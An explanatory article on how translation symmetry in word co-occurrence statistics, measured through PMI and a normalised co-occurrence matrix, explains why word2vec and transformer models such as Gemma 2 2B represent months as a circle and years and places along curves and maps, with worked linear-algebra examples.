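# How Statistical Symmetries in Language Shape the Geometry of Language-Model Representations

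## Word vectors, word counts and the shapes found in language models

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. At each stage of its calculation, the model represents each word as a long list of numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Google's small model Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 numbers for each word, which fix a point in a space nobody can picture. Distances and angles work there as they do in a room, so we can ask where words are relative to one another inside a model.

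Language models represent some families of words in regular arrangements. The twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. The years of history lie along a smooth curve with two ends. A simple formula recovers the latitude and longitude of cities from their representations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circle of months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered coordinates and dates from the Llama-2 models, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) traces a curve of release dates for songs, books and films in one of those models.

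These models learned from text, which is a single string of words, and were trained only to predict the next word. Month names appear in text in every order, and most sentences about Paris do not mention its latitude. Why, then, do the models' representations of months form a circle, and those of places a map?

The central work on this question is *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at Berkeley, EPFL, Johns Hopkins and Google DeepMind. The paper, from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that word counts can explain the shapes found in language models. The argument relies on a few ideas from linguistics and linear algebra.

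### Word vectors and co-occurrence

A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. The simplest way to get one is to count. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, begin with a window of four words on either side of the word of interest. In the snippet "is traditionally followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", the words "pie" and "a" both fall inside the window around "cherry". Two words co-occur when one falls inside the other's window. Going through the whole of Wikipedia this way gives counts like these:

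| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a word vector, shortened here to five numbers. The full vector has one number for every word in the vocabulary, and most of those numbers are zero. The two fruits have their large counts in the same column, and so do the two computing words. Linguists in the 1950s already suspected that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

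Raw counts are still a crude measure of similarity. A natural way to compare two rows is to multiply them column by column and add up the results. Cherry and strawberry score 27,004, but cherry and digital score 19,879, which is surprisingly close for two words with so little in common. Most of that second score comes from the "computer" and "data" columns, where cherry has almost nothing but digital has well over a thousand in each. Because common words dominate the comparison, a usable theory has to be based on how far a count exceeds what chance alone would produce.

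Researchers choose the size of the window. Karkada and colleagues count words up to 16 places away in each direction and give nearer words more weight. An adjacent word counts 16, the next one 15, and so on down to 1. In "January and February" the months are two places apart, so the phrase adds 15 to the pair's total, while a mention of February twenty words after January would add nothing. They ran this count on English Wikipedia, which came to about 2.7 billion words after cleaning. They counted the 25,000 most frequent words, which include the months, the years and the names of the US states. They report that the results are not very sensitive to the choice of window or weights.

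Researchers rarely use rows of 25,000 numbers directly. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which Google released in 2013, compress the same information into a few hundred numbers per word. As word2vec passes through a text, it moves the vectors of words that often co-occur towards similar directions and pushes those of unrelated words apart. The resulting vectors are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "sharp" has one vector for both "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

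### The residual stream of a transformer

The language models people now talk to are transformers, and a transformer does not stop at one vector per word. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts work by addition. In a slightly simplified form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also use in their survey of interpretability research, the vector *h* at layer *ℓ* is

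*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ* − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

Applying the formula at every layer shows that the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. Each part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so that output is available to all later parts.

A vector taken from the stream is a model representation of the word or phrase at that point. To get one for January, Karkada and colleagues feed Gemma 2 2B the sentence "The month of the year is January" and record the 2,304 numbers at the last token after each of the model's 26 layers. They do the same for the other months, which gives twelve vectors per layer. Unlike word2vec's vectors, these depend on the sentence around the word, so a different prompt would give somewhat different numbers.

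### How inner products fix a shape

Twelve lists of 2,304 numbers do not look like a circle. Some linear algebra turns them into a picture, and four invented vectors of two numbers each are enough to show how:

winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1).

Plotted, these vectors are the corners of a square, with winter opposite summer. The inner product of two vectors is the score from the fruit example, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Winter and spring give 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, and winter and summer give −1. The table of all such products is the Gram matrix.

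| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Every distance in the figure can be calculated from this table. The squared distance between two points is the sum of each point's product with itself, minus twice their product with each other. For winter and summer that is 1 + 1 − 2(−1) = 4, so they are 2 apart. For winter and spring it is 1 + 1 − 2(0) = 2, so they are about 1.41 apart.

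Suppose the square is rotated about its centre, so that winter is at (0.6, 0.8), spring at (−0.8, 0.6), summer at (−0.6, −0.8) and autumn at (0.8, −0.6). All eight coordinates change, but the Gram matrix stays the same. The inner product of winter and spring is still −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, and that of winter and summer is still −1. Conversely, any four vectors with this Gram matrix form the same square, up to a rotation or reflection. A theory of why the months form a circle therefore only has to predict the inner products, not any of the 2,304 numbers in January's vector.

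We can use eigenvectors to get from the table back to the picture. For example, we can assign 1 to winter, 0 to spring, −1 to summer and 0 to autumn. To multiply the Gram matrix by this pattern, we multiply each entry in a row by the number for its column and add the results. The winter row gives 1×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 2, and the four rows together give 2, 0, −2, 0, which is double the original pattern. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only scales, possibly flipping its sign, and the scaling factor, here 2, is its eigenvalue. An eigenvector treated as a pattern over words, with its eigenvalue as its strength, is also called an eigenmode.

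The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 also lists the first coordinates of the four seasons. An eigenvector of a Gram matrix gives one coordinate for every word when it is scaled so that its squared entries add up to its eigenvalue, and this pattern already meets that condition. The pattern 0, 1, 0, −1, which also has eigenvalue 2, gives the second coordinates. The remaining eigenvectors of this matrix have eigenvalue 0, so they give only zero coordinates, and the square lies in a plane.

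Real vectors never form such an exact square. Suppose each season had a third number, 0.1 for winter and summer and −0.1 for spring and autumn, so that the square is slightly buckled. A third pattern, 1, −1, 1, −1, would then have eigenvalue 0.04, while the other two would each have eigenvalue 2. The principal components of a set of vectors are the directions along which the set varies most, in decreasing order. Once the average vector has been subtracted, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix measure how much variation lies along each component. In the buckled square, the third component accounts for about 1 per cent of the total variation, and a plot of the first two leaves it out and shows an exact square.

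Pictures of months on a circle are usually plots of this sort. They project a figure that has more dimensions (up to eleven, for twelve months), so two points that nearly touch in the projection may be far apart in the full space. It therefore matters how much variation the dropped components carry and what pattern the months form along them.

### Linear probes

Principal components show whatever varies most, whereas a linear probe estimates a particular quantity from a vector. The probe is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, with weights that a regression has fitted to known examples. For example, suppose the four seasons have average temperatures of 2, 11, 20 and 11 degrees. For the flat square's vectors, the formula "11 minus 9 times the first entry" gives all four temperatures correctly.

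Four correct answers prove little, since the formula had three adjustable numbers to fit four temperatures. A probe on Gemma's vectors has over two thousand adjustable numbers, enough to match almost any set of labels on a short list of words. Researchers therefore fit the probe on some words, usually with a penalty on large weights, and score it on others. The usual score is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

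A good score on unseen words shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list inferring the second from the first as an improper use of probing.

### Two kinds of explanation

One possible explanation for the circle is that the model uses it to compute. Counting five months on from November means passing December and continuing from January, which is easy to do on a circle. Training rewards correct predictions, and some of these require calendar arithmetic, so training might favour an arrangement that makes the arithmetic easy. There is evidence that models calculate with such shapes. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles for days and months and concluded that two models use them for this kind of arithmetic. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve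 of character counts to decide where a line should break.

The other explanation is that word counts in the text already contain the shape, so any system that compresses the text well will pick it up. Places in one region share words for their language, food and weather, and people of one century share its vocabulary, so neighbours on the map or the timeline get similar vectors whether or not anything computes with them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by running probes on static word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. On tens of thousands of places and historical figures, the averages predicted coordinates with an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 does much better on the places, at 0.88 to 0.91, but the averages recover a good part of the map without a network processing the name.

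The two explanations can both be true. The explanation by computation is about what the circle does, while the explanation by word counts is mostly about where it came from, and a model could use a circle that came from the text. They conflict only if the explanation by computation is also meant to account for the circle's origin. If calendar arithmetic produces the circle, it should be missing from word2vec, which never does such arithmetic. If counts produce it, it should appear in word2vec too, and one should be able to calculate its form from the counts before looking at any model.

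Karkada and colleagues argue that the shapes found in language models come from statistics of word co-occurrence. They claim that how often two months, two years or two places appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space, a regularity they call translation symmetry. They argue that this symmetry determines the shape of the word vectors, and that language models show the same shapes because they learn from text with the same symmetry. Their mathematical proof covers word-embedding models, which learn only from co-occurrence. For Gemma 2 2B, they support the claim by comparing the predicted shapes with the measured ones.

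## How co-occurrence counts determine word vectors

Calculating the shape that word vectors form from word counts requires a formula that turns counts into vectors. Word2vec adjusts its vectors step by step, and for years nobody had a formula for the final result. In 2014 researchers worked out the target of this training, and in 2025 researchers worked out the vectors that a close approximation of word2vec learns.

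### Measuring co-occurrence against chance

Raw counts made "cherry" look similar to "digital", and the usual remedy is to compare each pair's count with the count expected by chance. Let P(i) be the share of the text that word i makes up, and P(i, j) the share of co-occurring pairs made up of words i and j. If words appeared at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i) × P(j), so two words that each make up a thousandth of the text would account for one pair in a million. If they actually account for two in a million, they co-occur at twice the chance rate.

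Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks brought into language research in 1990, is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

In the example it is log 2, or 0.693. It is zero for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts and negative for a pair that co-occurs less often.

The normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*, has an entry for every pair of words. The entry is the excess over chance, divided by the average of the actual rate and the chance rate:

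M* = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)].

In the example this gives (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.667, close to the PMI. Other ratios compare as follows:

| Actual rate ÷ chance rate | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.667 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.636 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 1.960 |

A short calculation explains the agreement in the middle of the table. If x is the M* entry, the ratio of actual to chance rate is (1 + x/2)/(1 − x/2), so PMI = log(1 + x/2) − log(1 − x/2). Each logarithm is an infinite series in x. Subtracting one from the other cancels the terms in x² and x⁴ and leaves

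PMI = x + x³/12 + x⁵/80 + …

The first correction is of third order, so it is tiny when x is small. For x = 0.667 it adds 0.025, which brings the total to 0.691.

M* and PMI diverge when two words appear together much more or much less often than they would by chance. M* stays between −2 and 2, whereas PMI is unbounded and equals minus infinity for the many pairs of words that never appear together.

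### Latent semantic analysis and word2vec

Researchers were compressing tables of counts long before word2vec. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) tried to improve document searches. Two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20 per cent of the time, so a search for one word misses documents that use another. The researchers made a table of which terms, out of several thousand, appeared in each of one or two thousand abstracts. They then applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a rectangular table into patterns of decreasing strength, much as eigenvectors do for a square one.

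Keeping about 100 patterns gave every term and document a list of about 100 numbers. If 95 of the 100 documents that contain "access" also contain "retrieval", the compressed table will tend to place the other five near "retrieval" too, so a search for that word can find them.

Word2vec seemed to be a different kind of method because it trains a small network. Its training data mixes genuine pairs of words from the text with randomly drawn pairs. Training adjusts the word vectors so that 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the inner product of the pair's two vectors, gives the probability that a pair is genuine.

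Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, calculated the best value of the inner product s for each pair. If there are as many random pairs as genuine ones, words i and j appear together at the rate P(i, j) among the genuine pairs and P(i) P(j) among the random ones. When two words co-occur at twice the chance rate, two out of three of their appearances are genuine, so the formula should give a probability of 2/3, which it does when s = log 2. In general, the best value of s is the pair's PMI. If the program draws k random pairs for each genuine one, every best value falls by log k.

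Word2vec is trained to find vectors whose inner products reproduce a table of PMI values. This is called factorising the table, and word2vec does it without constructing the table.

The calculation assumes that every inner product can take its best value independently of the others. In practice this is impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words with 200 numbers per word has only 2 million adjustable numbers to match about 50 million distinct pairs. Word2vec can therefore only approximate the best values, and the 2014 result did not determine which approximation it learns.

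Minimizing total squared error doesn't work on a table that contains minus infinity, because every finite approximation has infinite error. Levy and Goldberg therefore replaced all negative values with zero and compressed the result. Their vectors matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as word2vec's. On grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", their best version answered 45 per cent correctly, against 63 per cent for word2vec. They suspected that word2vec did better because it gives frequent pairs more weight.

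Some of the apparent differences between methods came from settings such as the window size. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) built 672 sets of word vectors and tuned every method in the same way. No method was consistently best, although word2vec kept its lead on grammatical analogies. Co-occurrence counts evidently contain most of what word2vec learns, but there was still no formula for its vectors.

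### A version of word2vec with an exact solution

Earlier work had found the ideal inner products between word vectors first and imposed the limit on the number of dimensions afterwards. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025), Karkada, Simon and colleagues simplified the loss, the penalty that training reduces, until they could solve the problem with the limit in place.

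For one pair of words the loss is

P(i, j) log(1 + e^(−s)) + P(i) P(j) log(1 + e^s).

The first term penalises a low inner product for genuine pairs, and the second penalises a high one for random pairs. Near s = 0, log(1 + e^s) is close to log 2 + s/2 + s²/8. Substituting this and dropping the constant gives a parabola:

⅛[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)] s² − ½[P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] s.

The parabola as² − bs is lowest at s = b/(2a), which here equals the corresponding entry of M*. M* therefore contains the ideal inner products for the simplified loss, as PMI does for the original loss.

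The parabola is steeper for frequent pairs, so an error on them raises the loss more. Finding the best vectors under arbitrary weights is computationally intractable, so the second simplification weights all pairs equally. Word2vec already partly evens out the weights by randomly skipping many occurrences of words like "the". The third simplification gives each word one vector instead of the two that word2vec trains. After these changes, the loss is a constant times the sum, over all pairs, of the squared difference between the inner product of the pair's vectors and its M* entry.

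### From eigenmodes to coordinates

Four words are enough to show what the solution looks like. Suppose their M* entries are these (the numbers are invented):

| | cherry | strawberry | digital | information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 1.5 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| strawberry | 1.1 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| digital | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| information | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

This matrix has four eigenmodes, written here so that the squares of each pattern's entries add up to 1:

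| Eigenvalue | cherry | strawberry | digital | information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The strongest mode separates fruit from computing, and the two weakest separate cherry from strawberry and digital from information.

A symmetric matrix is the sum of its eigenmodes. To recover the entry for two words, we multiply each eigenvalue by both words' numbers in that mode and add up the results. For cherry and digital this gives 4.6 × 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.0, as in the table. Now split each eigenvalue into two equal factors, √4.6 × √4.6 and so on, and attach one factor to each word. The sum turns into the inner product of two lists, one per word, and those lists are the word vectors:

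coordinate of a word = its entry in the eigenvector × √eigenvalue.

Cherry's vector is (1.07, 0.39, 0.45, 0) and strawberry's is (1.07, 0.39, −0.45, 0). Their inner product is 1.1, which again matches the table. The four vectors would match the table equally well if they were all rotated in the same way.

Eckart and Young published a theorem in 1936 showing that keeping the strongest modes gives the smallest total squared error for a given vector length. With only one number per word, cherry and strawberry would both become 1.07, and digital and information would both become −1.07. These vectors distinguish fruit from computing but not cherry from strawberry.

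When Levy and colleagues compressed their tables of counts, they tried scaling each pattern by its full strength, by the square root of its strength, or not at all. Using the full strength lowered the average word-similarity score from about 0.61 to 0.55, and they wrote that the theoretical reason was unclear. In the simplified word2vec, the square root makes the inner products of the vectors reproduce M*. It also affects the shapes, because it sets how far a set of words spreads along each principal component. Leaving out the scaling made little difference to the word-similarity scores, but it would make the weak components as large as the strong ones.

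### The order in which training finds the modes

The modes emerge during training in order of strength, strongest first. While the vectors are close to zero, each step adds to them roughly their product with M*, scaled by a small constant. Multiplying by M* scales each mode by its eigenvalue, so each mode grows exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Growth levels off as the inner products approach their targets.

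The squared size of a mode therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and it reaches half its final value at about the time

τ = (1/λ) log(λ/s₀²),

where λ is the eigenvalue and s₀² is the squared size at the start. If every mode in the fruit example starts at 0.0001, the strongest one arrives after 2.3 units of time, the second after 14.5 and the last two after 20.7. The vectors would separate fruit from computing long before they separated cherry from strawberry.

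The proof covers vectors that already line up with the eigenmodes when training begins. Karkada, Simon and colleagues argue that small random vectors line up while they are still tiny, and they conjecture that this argument can be made into a full proof. In their experiments, the predicted curves also fitted well when training began from the larger random vectors that word2vec normally uses.

On Wikipedia, the strongest modes correspond to broad topics. The words nearest the first component include "jones", "scott" and "gary", which are typical of biographies. Those nearest the second include "government", "council" and "national", and those nearest the third include "adjacent", "located" and "road". The eleventh component of word2vec's vectors corresponds to warfare. By the hundredth component, the nearest words have no obvious topic in common.

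### How well the approximation matches word2vec

To test whether the simplifications removed what makes word2vec work, Karkada, Simon and colleagues trained both versions on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. They also computed vectors directly from three tables: M*, PMI, and PMI with its negative values set to zero.

The first test consists of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The model's answer is the word whose vector is closest to king + woman − man. The other two tests, MEN and WordSim353, compare how the model and people rank word pairs by similarity, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

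| Method | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct from M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Direct from PMI, negatives set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Direct from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Vectors computed from M*, without training, score within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies, while the usual fix for PMI scores 17 points below word2vec. Analogies are a more informative comparison than the similarity tests, on which the top four methods score almost the same. The principal components of the simplified model also closely match those of word2vec.

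PMI poorly predicts where training ends, even though it is the exact optimum of the original loss. According to the paper, this is because the loss is nearly flat over a very wide region, so training stops far from the optimum. An approximation that is accurate near zero, where training starts, predicts the end point better.

Further experiments tested the simplifications separately. Replacing the loss with its approximation hardly changed how the modes grew. Weighting all pairs equally was the larger departure from word2vec, because it made the modes appear cleanly one after another, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly. The comparison leaves out GloVe, another popular word-embedding model.

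The 2026 work on months and years relies heavily on this agreement. Karkada and colleagues computed M* from Wikipedia, found its eigenvectors and used the formula to obtain word vectors, rather than training word2vec. Their finding that the word vectors of the months form a circle is therefore about vectors from the formula. These benchmarks are the main evidence that word2vec's own vectors would look similar.

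### Negative eigenmodes

The formula takes the square root of an eigenvalue, which is not a real number if the eigenvalue is negative. About half of the eigenvalues computed from Wikipedia are negative. Of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M* in the 2025 experiments, only 4,795 were zero or positive. The 25,000-word matrix in the 2026 paper also has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

A negative eigenvalue can arise when two words co-occur with each other more strongly than each does with itself. Suppose the M* entry for salt and pepper is 1.6, while the entries for salt with salt and pepper with pepper are both 1.0. One mode of the resulting 2×2 matrix has eigenvalue 2.6 and gives both words 0.71. The other has eigenvalue −0.6 and gives salt 0.71 and pepper −0.71.

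In a symmetric factorisation, each word has a single vector, and the Gram matrix of the vectors must approximate M*. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix measure variation, so they cannot be negative. The best vectors in the two-word example therefore keep only the first mode and give both words the coordinate 1.14. Every inner product is then 1.3, although the targets were 1.6 and 1.0. This restriction did not harm the 2025 experiments, because a 200-dimensional model can use only 200 modes and M* has thousands with positive eigenvalues.

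An asymmetric factorisation gives each word two vectors, as the original word2vec does. One represents the word itself, and the other represents it as part of another word's context. M* then has to match the inner products between word vectors and context vectors. These vectors match it exactly:

| | Word vector | Context vector |
|---|---|---|
| salt | (1.14, 0.55) | (1.14, −0.55) |
| pepper | (1.14, −0.55) | (1.14, 0.55) |

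The dot product of salt's word vector with pepper's context vector is 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, and with salt's own context vector it is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. Because one eigenvalue is −0.6, its coordinates use the square root of 0.6, and the minus sign goes into the context vectors.

The shape of a set of words, however, depends only on the word vectors. Salt's inner product with itself is now 1.6 and its inner product with pepper is 1.0. In M*, these two values are swapped. The Gram matrix of the word vectors is M* with every negative eigenvalue made positive, written |M*|, and its eigenvalues are 2.6 and 0.6.

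Karkada and colleagues use this asymmetric version, which requires an extra assumption. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the context vectors to compensate leaves every product between the two sets unchanged, so a circle of months could become an ellipse without changing the loss. To rule this out, they assume that the table of context vectors starts out as a randomly rotated copy of the table of word vectors. Training then keeps the two sets equal in size along every component.

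If there are enough dimensions, the shape formed by the vectors for the twelve months depends only on the months' twelve-by-twelve block of |M*|. Calculating that block requires the eigenvectors of the full matrix, which covers all 25,000 words. The predictions use the corresponding block of M* instead, because it requires only the counts for the months. Karkada and colleagues say this substitution is why the predictions usually get the absolute size of the coordinates wrong.

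Replacing M* with |M*| preserves the patterns. In the Wikipedia counts for the months, the positive and negative parts of M* each have translation symmetry, so their sum, |M*|, does too. The researchers also observed, but did not prove, that the relative sizes of the components come out right. A likely reason is that curves of the same exponential form fit both M* and |M*|. If two such curves differ mainly in height, every predicted coordinate is wrong by the same factor, which changes the size of the figure the months form but not its shape.

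## What a symmetry in text statistics is and how closely text obeys it

Because the word vectors come from M*, any regular shape they form must come from a regularity in M*. Karkada and colleagues propose that, for months, years and places, M* has translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two words depends only on the distance between them on an underlying scale, such as the calendar. January and February should then have the same entry as July and August, or December and January.

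### Translation symmetry

The exact definition gives each word a position on its scale. April is at 4, the year 1776 is at 1776, and Paris has two coordinates, its latitude and longitude. On a ring, distance means the shorter way round, so December and January are 1 apart and not 11. A set of words has translation symmetry if, for every pair of words i and j in the set,

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × R(distance between i and j),

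where R is some function that gives the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate. When we put this into the formula for M*, the product P(i) P(j) cancels and leaves

M* = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1).

The right-hand side depends only on distance, so we can write it as a function, C(distance), called the co-occurrence kernel. If months one apart co-occur at three times the chance rate, then C(1) = 2 × 2/4 = 1, and the entry for all twelve pairs of neighbouring months is 1.

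In geometry, a translation slides everything by the same amount. Sliding every month three places along the calendar turns January and February into April and May. The distance between the two months stays the same, so their M* entry should stay the same too.

Karkada and colleagues expect this symmetry because no point on such a scale is special unless something else singles it out. Christmas sets December apart, for example, so the expectation has to be checked against the counts. The definition does not specify the form of the kernel. Text in which months six apart co-occurred most often would still have translation symmetry, provided all six such pairs had the same entry.

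### Similar meanings, equal frequencies and symmetric networks

Words with similar meanings need not appear together. "Five" and "six" fit equally well into "there are five birds on the tree", but the sentence needs only one of them. *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law* (Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) points out that two words get similar vectors when they are used similarly across all contexts, even if they never appear together. Translation symmetry, by contrast, concerns how often the words themselves appear together, so we can check it for the months using only the twelve-by-twelve block of M*, without knowing which other words surround them.

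The words also don't have to be equally frequent. If a text mentioned March twice as often, in the same kinds of sentences, the rate at which March and April appear together would double, and so would the rate expected by chance, leaving their M* entry unchanged. A text could likewise mention 1990 far more often than 1790 and still have translation symmetry.

Translation symmetry is a property of the text, so we can measure it without a network. Neural networks also have symmetries of their own. If we swap two neurons in a layer together with all their connections, the network's output stays the same, whatever text it learned from.

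A circle inside a network does not prove that its training data had the symmetry. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network on addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated in the data, yet the network arranged them in a circle because the task required it.

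### Circulant and Toeplitz matrices

Translation symmetry leaves a visible pattern in M*. Suppose the kernel is 1.2 at distance 0, 0.6 at distance 1, 0.3 at distance 2 and 0.15 at distance 3 (the numbers are invented). On a ring of four seasons it gives this table:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| spring | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| summer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
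| autumn | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry moving round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is a circulant matrix. On an open line of four decades, the same kernel gives a different table:

| | 1900s | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 1910s | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1920s | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
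| 1930s | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Every diagonal running down to the right still contains a single repeated number, which makes this a Toeplitz matrix. But decades don't wrap round as seasons do, so the 1900s and the 1930s are as far apart as the table allows, while winter and autumn are neighbours. The first and last rows also add up to only 2.25, while the two middle rows, like every row for the seasons, add up to 2.7. Because of these differences, months and years need separate calculations and form different shapes.

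Both patterns tightly constrain the entries of M*. The block for the twelve months has 78 entries, counting January–March and March–January as one, and translation symmetry reduces them to seven values, one for each distance from 0 to 6 months. For the 321 years from 1700 to 2020, it reduces 51,681 entries to 321 values. Places are unevenly spaced, so their table has no diagonals of equal entries, although the same definition applies.

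### Months and years on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues looked for these patterns in their Wikipedia counts. The block of M* for the months looks circulant. They also plotted its entries against the interval between the months, with bars showing how much the entries at each interval vary. An exponential curve fits the entries well, so co-occurrence falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

On a ring, the curve needs an adjustment. A text that mentions January and April may mean the January three months before April, the January nine months after it, or one in a more distant year. The kernel therefore adds up an exponential term for each possibility:

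C(*d*) = e^(−*d*/*s*) + e^(−(12−*d*)/*s*) + e^(−(12+*d*)/*s*) + …,

where *d* is the interval in months and *s* sets how fast the terms shrink. If *s* is 3 months, the terms for January and April are 0.368, 0.050, 0.007 and so on, which add up to 0.425. The later terms matter most for months on opposite sides of the year. From an interval of five months to one of six, a simple exponential with the same *s* would fall by 28 per cent, but the adjusted curve falls by only 5 per cent, from 0.291 to 0.276.

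The exponential curve does not fit the diagonal of the table, which measures how often a text repeats a month within 16 words. There is no obvious reason why repetition should follow the same curve as co-occurrence between different months. The misfit counts against the exponential curve but not against translation symmetry, which on the diagonal requires only that the twelve entries be equal.

Karkada and colleagues argue that the misfit is harmless. If a pattern *v* is an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue λ, adding a number κ to every diagonal entry gives

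(M* + κI)*v* = (λ + κ)*v*,

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The patterns stay the same and all the eigenvalues move by the same amount, so their order stays the same too. The proportions of the shape do change, however, because coordinates scale with the square root of the eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 2.0 and 0.8, the weaker pattern is 0.63 times the size of the stronger one. If both fall by 0.3, it is only 0.54 times the size.

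The table for years looks close to a Toeplitz matrix, and an exponential again describes how its entries fall with distance. Some entries are negative, which an exponential can't be, so the researchers added a constant to all the measured values before fitting the curve. This doesn't change the shape the word vectors form, because the squared distance between two vectors is 2C(0) − 2C(*d*), so the constant cancels out.

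Prieto and colleagues used a different method and found a similar pattern in the names of the months. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and calculated the correlations between them. January appeared with February and December more often than with August. Their blocks are much longer than a window of 16 words on either side, so the pattern does not depend on counting only close neighbours. Both results come from Wikipedia, though, and an encyclopaedia contains many more dates than a novel or a conversation.

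### Scoring an approximate symmetry

No real text has exactly equal entries for all pairs of months at the same distance, so the useful measure is how nearly equal they are. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, replace all the entries that the symmetry would make equal with their average and then check how well these averages predict the original entries. The score is

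*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the averages) / (squared errors of a single overall average).

Suppose, for example, that the entries for neighbouring seasons are 0.7 for winter and spring, 0.5 for spring and summer, 0.6 for summer and autumn, and 0.6 for autumn and winter. The entries for opposite seasons are 0.1 for winter and summer and 0.3 for spring and autumn. The average is 0.6 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites. The squared errors add up to 0.04 when each entry is predicted by its group's average, and to 0.253 when every entry is predicted by the overall average of 0.467. *R*² is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.253 = 0.84.

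This score should be compared with a shuffled baseline, because averaging within groups explains some variation even if the groups are meaningless. The baseline is the score recalculated with the labels assigned to the wrong words. Four seasons can be arranged around a ring in only two other orders, which score 0.40 and 0.08. The correct order scores higher than both, but with so few words a wrong order can still reach 0.40.

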